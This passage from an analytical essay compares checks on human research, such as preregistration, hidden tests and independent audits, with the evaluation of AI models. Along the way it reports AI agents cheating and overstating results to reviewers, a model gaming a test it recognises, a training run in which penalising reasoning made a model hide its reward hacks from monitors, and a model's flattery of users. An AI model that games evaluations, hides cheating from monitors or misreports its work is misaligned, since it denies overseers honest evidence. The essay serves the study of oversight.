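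Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the decline. Industry support can't easily account for it, since 23 of the later trials had such support and it should favour positive results. But ordinary care for heart patients has improved, which leaves less for a new treatment to add, and the institute took a more direct part in running the later trials. Because registration arrived everywhere at once, the data can't separate its effect from these changes, and Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that it caused the decline. The pooled trials showed no significant effect on deaths from all causes in either period, which fits their suspicion because death is hard to redefine as an outcome. However, many of the early trials were too small to detect a change in deaths.

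Registration also needs enforcing. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that many trials changed their main outcome after the listed start date, and that these changes were associated with significant results. Enforcement is easier with an AI analyst, because a developer can withhold the data until the agent has filed its plan. A separate program can then apply the plan's decision rule, which matters because in the immigration experiment Claude Code sometimes wrote such a rule and then ignored it. In training, the developer could score the plan before any result exists, but somebody would still have to judge the plan and could overrate it.

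Changing what gets published may also fail to change how researchers work. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Correction to ‘Open science and modified funding lotteries’*, modelled reforms that brought more negative results into print and improved peer review. In the model, false findings in journals became rarer, but the reforms were less likely to improve laboratories' methods while laboratories were still rewarded for publishing more. Awarding grants by lottery among all proposals that met a standard of rigour worked better, especially when combined with the other reforms.

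A lottery can help a rater too. In the earlier example of outputs with a rare trick, the best-rated of a hundred averaged only about 0.8 standard deviations better than a typical output. If the rater draws at random from the 20 best-rated, they pick an output with the trick about one time in twenty, and the average rises to about 0.95. Without any tricks, the lottery would do worse, averaging 1.0 instead of the 1.8 from choosing the best-rated output. Developers could imitate the lottery by giving every answer above a pass mark the same score, but a trick that always cleared the mark would still spread over many rounds of training.

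### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Ordinary preregistration offers little protection when researchers use a language model to measure things. Social scientists now use these models to label large collections of text, for example by political position. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 such labelling tasks with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the labels. By choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the instructions, a researcher could get a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses that had no true effect. Researchers who weren't trying to get a particular result were also at risk, since even the best models led to wrong conclusions on about 31% of hypotheses, more often by missing a real effect than by showing a false one.

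A researcher can privately try different wordings on a public model, then preregister the one that gives the desired answer. To prevent this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah propose in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that researchers run the analysis on a model that isn't out yet, so they can't test wordings on it beforehand. The researcher registers the exact instructions and settings, along with rules for which future models qualify, and uses the first qualifying model to come out.

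They tested the idea on two questions with known answers: how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 an AI had written (presumably none), and in how many of 100 pairs of food diaries the second day had fewer calories (about half). They tried 11 set-ups on 20 models and counted a set-up as a successful distortion if its answer was at least 3 percentage points too high. On the next model, the distortion did not recur in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. They also preregistered a test, in which six of seven distortions failed on the next model. The median wait for a new model was 10.3 days.

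Much of the success with the diaries may be chance. With only 100 pairs, a model guessing at random would cross the 3-point line about 31% of the time. Statistical significance would take 59 answers out of 100 instead of 53, and only two of the 184 valid diary results reached 59%. About 76% of those results were below the 3-point line, so a set-up that had crossed it once was hardly more likely than any other to cross it on the next model. The proposal still has some use, because p-hackers collect lucky results and a fresh measurement removes them. But the diary results are weak evidence about strong distortions, particularly those caused by errors that most models share.

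A developer could apply the same idea to safety by committing to a test, a pass mark and the consequences of failure before training the model to be tested. But unlike the social scientist, the developer controls how the next model turns out, and a developer who knew the questions could train the model to do well on them. The commitment would be stronger if an outsider kept the questions secret from the developer.

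### A test that nobody is rewarded on

The federal test that exposed Kentucky's inflated scores worked because teachers had no reason to prepare pupils for it. A developer's hidden tests can work the same way, as long as training doesn't use the scores. But a developer who trains several versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on the hidden tests has started to reward that score.

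Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a model, each of which misleads its users in 10% of cases, and checks each version on 200 cases. By chance, the results will typically be about 2 percentage points too high or too low, and the best of the 20 will show a rate of about 6%. The company could sincerely report that its chosen version misleads users much less than the others, although the choice made no difference. Testing that version on new cases would show a rate of about 10%.

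With 20,000 cases, the best version would show about 9.6%, so a larger test nearly eliminates this error. A larger test doesn't help if one version has learned to recognise the test and behaves well only there, because the company would pick that version however many cases it used.

Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research suggests that something like this contributed to Anthropic's favourable descriptions of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Greenblatt thinks the company fitted its models too closely to its own measures and its staff's experience of using them. Greenblatt's unusually hard tasks would explain another part of the gap. This is a guess, because outsiders can't see how many versions a company rejected or why.

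A test stays reliable for longer when a developer uses its scores to choose between models than when the developer trains on them. Picking one of 20 versions is a single decision, whereas training on the scores could adjust the model thousands of times. The developer can keep the test reliable even longer by using it rarely, and can replace it when it is no longer reliable.

Replacing a test is easier with AI than in schools. Nobody can give a new test to Kentucky's fourth-graders of 1994, but anyone with access to an old model can give it one. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over what its written reasoning shows than any current model, which matters because developers read that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Nobody knew this when the model came out in February 2026, because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet.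 A test written after a model's training can't have influenced that training, so it gives unusually clean evidence, but people may have been using the model for months by then.

### Can a copy be an independent reviewer?

In Gujarat, auditors became more honest when the plants they audited no longer chose or paid them and someone re-checked their readings. An AI reviewer has no fee to lose, so a developer might expect a second copy of the model to judge the first copy's work fairly.

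Greenblatt found that reviewers often caught cheating in relatively straightforward cases if they were instructed to be critical and not to trust existing descriptions of the work. On harder projects, they were much more likely to miss it unless Greenblatt told them to look for cheating and specified what kind. Their assessments could also be surprisingly poor guides to progress, partly because agents that cheated and overstated their results got less done but looked better. Greenblatt blames gullible reviewers as well as misleading reports. These findings come from one person's experience and don't include error rates.

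Some of these faults have remedies that resemble Gujarat's. A developer can choose the reviewer and write its instructions, so the agent can't arrange a softer review. The developer can also withhold the agent's account of its work and have the reviewer rerun the code, just as the engineering colleges in Gujarat took their own readings instead of rereading the auditors' reports. Naming the kind of cheating to look for is harder, because it only works for tricks already discovered.

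A copy will still tend to make the same mistakes as the original. Suppose a false assumption spoils 10% of an agent's papers, and a reviewer who doesn't share the assumption would notice it 80% of the time. Review would then reduce the share of spoiled papers to 2%. If the reviewer shares the assumption in three-quarters of those cases and so misses the error, 8% will still get through. Paying the reviewer differently, or not at all, would not change this.

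AI reviewers can do well when the work comes from someone else. In Litvak's experiment, they found most of the errors planted in psychology papers, but nobody had selected those errors for their ability to get past an AI reviewer. If a developer rewards an agent whenever the reviewer approves its work, the review becomes a less reliable check, as a hidden test does when developers train on it.

A small check by people can be more useful than a large one by models. Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers combined human labels with many model labels and made no statistical correction. Extra labels from a model reduce random error but repeat any bias it has. The comparison is biased towards people because human labels also defined the right answers. A sample of 100 also misses many real effects, and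 even with 1,000 human labels, about 20% of the conclusions were wrong.

### A penalty applied to the wrong text

People can punish only the misconduct they detect. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, heavy penalties for failed replications didn't stop careless methods from spreading, because some careless laboratories escaped them by luck. In AI training, a penalty can also reduce the signs of misconduct without stopping it.

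Suppose a model can earn one point for passing a coding task. Honest attempts pass 40% of the time and a forbidden shortcut passes 90% of the time. If the grader deducts 0.6 points whenever the model's written reasoning mentions the shortcut, the average rewards are:

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Solves the task honestly | 0.4 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0.3 |
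| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 0.9 |

The penalty makes a shortcut less rewarding than honest work if the model discusses it openly, but doesn't reduce the reward for a shortcut the model leaves unmentioned. Training will therefore favour unmentioned shortcuts, even if the model never intends to hide anything.

Something similar happened by accident at Google. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the passage that Cheng quotes, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in that reasoning during training, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

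If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who found hacks only by reading the reasoning would have seen a slight improvement even though the total rose, and someone who just counted suspicious words would have seen a much larger one.

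In a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This makes it likely that the penalty caused the silence, though comparing two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model. The result is more credible because Baker and colleagues had earlier found that training on a model's reasoning also hid reward hacking. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

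Developers can instead penalise a shortcut when hidden tests or an inspection of the code reveal it, and leave the reasoning out of the score. An employer would struggle to do the same, because employees who know that a manager reads their e-mails will be careful what they write, whatever the manager promises. A model's reasoning is more likely to stay candid if the score doesn't depend on it, at least until the model learns from other text that developers read it. But if a company uses the reasoning as a second measure and rejects every version whose reasoning mentions cheating, it will tend to keep the versions that cheat without mentioning it.

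### How long errors last

All these remedies do more good if errors come to light quickly. The delays in the cases discussed so far range from days to more than a decade. Each runs from the end of the period the misleading result covered, unless the table gives another starting point.

| Field | Misleading or unnoticed result | What exposed it | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | Texas's gains, 1994–1998 | Comparison with the federal test, 2000 | 2 years |
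| Schools | Kentucky's reading gains, 1992–1994 | Comparison with the federal test, 1998 | 4 years |
| Science | Brian Wansink's findings on eating | Investigations of the laboratory's analyses | Over 10 years from the first findings |
| Auditing | Enron's accounts for 2000 | Bankruptcy, December 2001 | 1 year |
| Auditing | Waste Management's accounts, 1992–1996 | Regulators' case, settled by Andersen in 2001 | Up to 5 years |
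| AI | GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | Users' complaints | 3 days from release |
| AI | Gemini 3.1 Pro's control over its reasoning | A later benchmark | Up to 8 months from release |

Typical delays are probably longer, because these are well-known cases and errors that nobody has found aren't counted. How long an error lasts seems to depend more on what exposes it than on the field. Science often has neither a collapse like Enron's nor a second test like Kentucky's, since nobody has to repeat a study. Wansink's work had already influenced public policy by the time it was discredited, and journals eventually retracted 18 of the laboratory's papers.

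Some of the delay in science comes before anyone can start checking. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* reports that trials in the main American registry took a median of 29 months to report results in 2007 and 10 months in 2020. An AI agent's results and code can be ready for checking as soon as it finishes, although someone still has to read them.

The two AI cases differ for the same reason as the human ones. Anyone could recognise GPT-4o's flattery, but Gemini's unusual trait went unnoticed until someone built a test for it. An error in safety research would probably resemble the Gemini case, because users can't tell when a method for detecting scheming doesn't work.

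Eight months is quick for science, but AI companies also make decisions faster. Thomas and colleagues' study covered 20 models that four companies released between August 2025 and May 2026, or about one every 15 days. At that rate, the companies would release about 95 more in four years, the time it took to expose Kentucky's reading gains. If all the companies used the same flawed safety test, each of those releases could depend on it. Once somebody found the flaw, the companies could run a corrected test on every model they had kept, but they couldn't undo what those models had already done.
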